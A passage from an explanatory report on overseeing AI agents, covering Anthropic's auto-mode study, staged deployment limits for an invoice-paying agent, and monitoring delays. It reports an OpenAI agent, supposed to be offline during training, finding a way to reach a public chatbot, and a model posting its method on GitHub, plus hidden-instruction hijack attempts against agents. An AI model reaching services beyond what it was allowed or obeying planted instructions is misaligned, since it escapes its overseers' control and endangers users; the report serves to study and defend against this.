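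Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers let 910 through and auto mode let 116 through, so auto mode would let fewer through even if longer unsupervised sessions led agents to attempt seven times as many dangerous commands.

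The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who could lose a real database. Data from real use show a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

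An outside company also tried to hijack agents running in auto mode by hiding malicious instructions in what they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%.

Anthropic introduced the change to individual and team plans first, while business customers had time to review it. In October it announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Because both modes remain in use, Anthropic could test its forecast properly by randomly assigning willing users to either mode.

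### Staged deployment

In a staged deployment, a company gives an agent a little authority, monitors it, and adds more only if the results are good. The company should decide in advance what results would be good enough and what would make it stop. Otherwise, it may be tempted to explain failures away. The stages for the firm with the invoice-paying agent might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Most it can pay out in a day | Condition for the next stage |
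|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest payments, which a person makes | Nothing by itself | 300 suggestions without a serious error |
| 2 | Pay known suppliers up to $500 each | $2,000 | 1,000 payments without a serious error |
| 3 | Pay known suppliers up to $5,000 each | $20,000 | The firm reviews the evidence again |

The agent would return to stage 1 if it paid a fraudster or made any attempt to get around a limit. It would also return to stage 1 if the firm switched to a new model, unless the firm had evidence that the new model behaves like the old one. Pan and colleagues report that new models can break an agent's existing workflow, and that some teams keep running the old model for this reason.

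A staged deployment produces evidence that a simulation can't, because the suppliers, software and fraudsters are real. The firm still needs just as much evidence, since even 300 suggestions without a serious error can't rule out ten failures in the next 1,000 payments. But failures during the early stages cost less.

Good results at one stage may also fail to predict the next. Fraudsters have little reason to attack an agent that can pay only $500, so it may look safe until the firm raises its limit. The person who checks payments in stage 1 may also become careless over time. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

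The greatest weakness of staged deployment is that a stopping rule takes effect only after something has gone wrong. When OpenAI's model posted its results on GitHub, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did little harm, but a leak of customers' medical records could do much more and would be just as impossible to undo.

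Monitoring can also be too slow. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after that, according to Mint. An agent making one payment a minute could make about 165 payments in that time.

For severe or irreversible failures, a company therefore has to limit what the agent can do before the first stage begins. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. A company whose agent needs outside access could require a person's approval only for irreversible actions. If these actions are as rare as Anthropic's figures suggest, people would get few requests and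 might read them more carefully. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it shows them.
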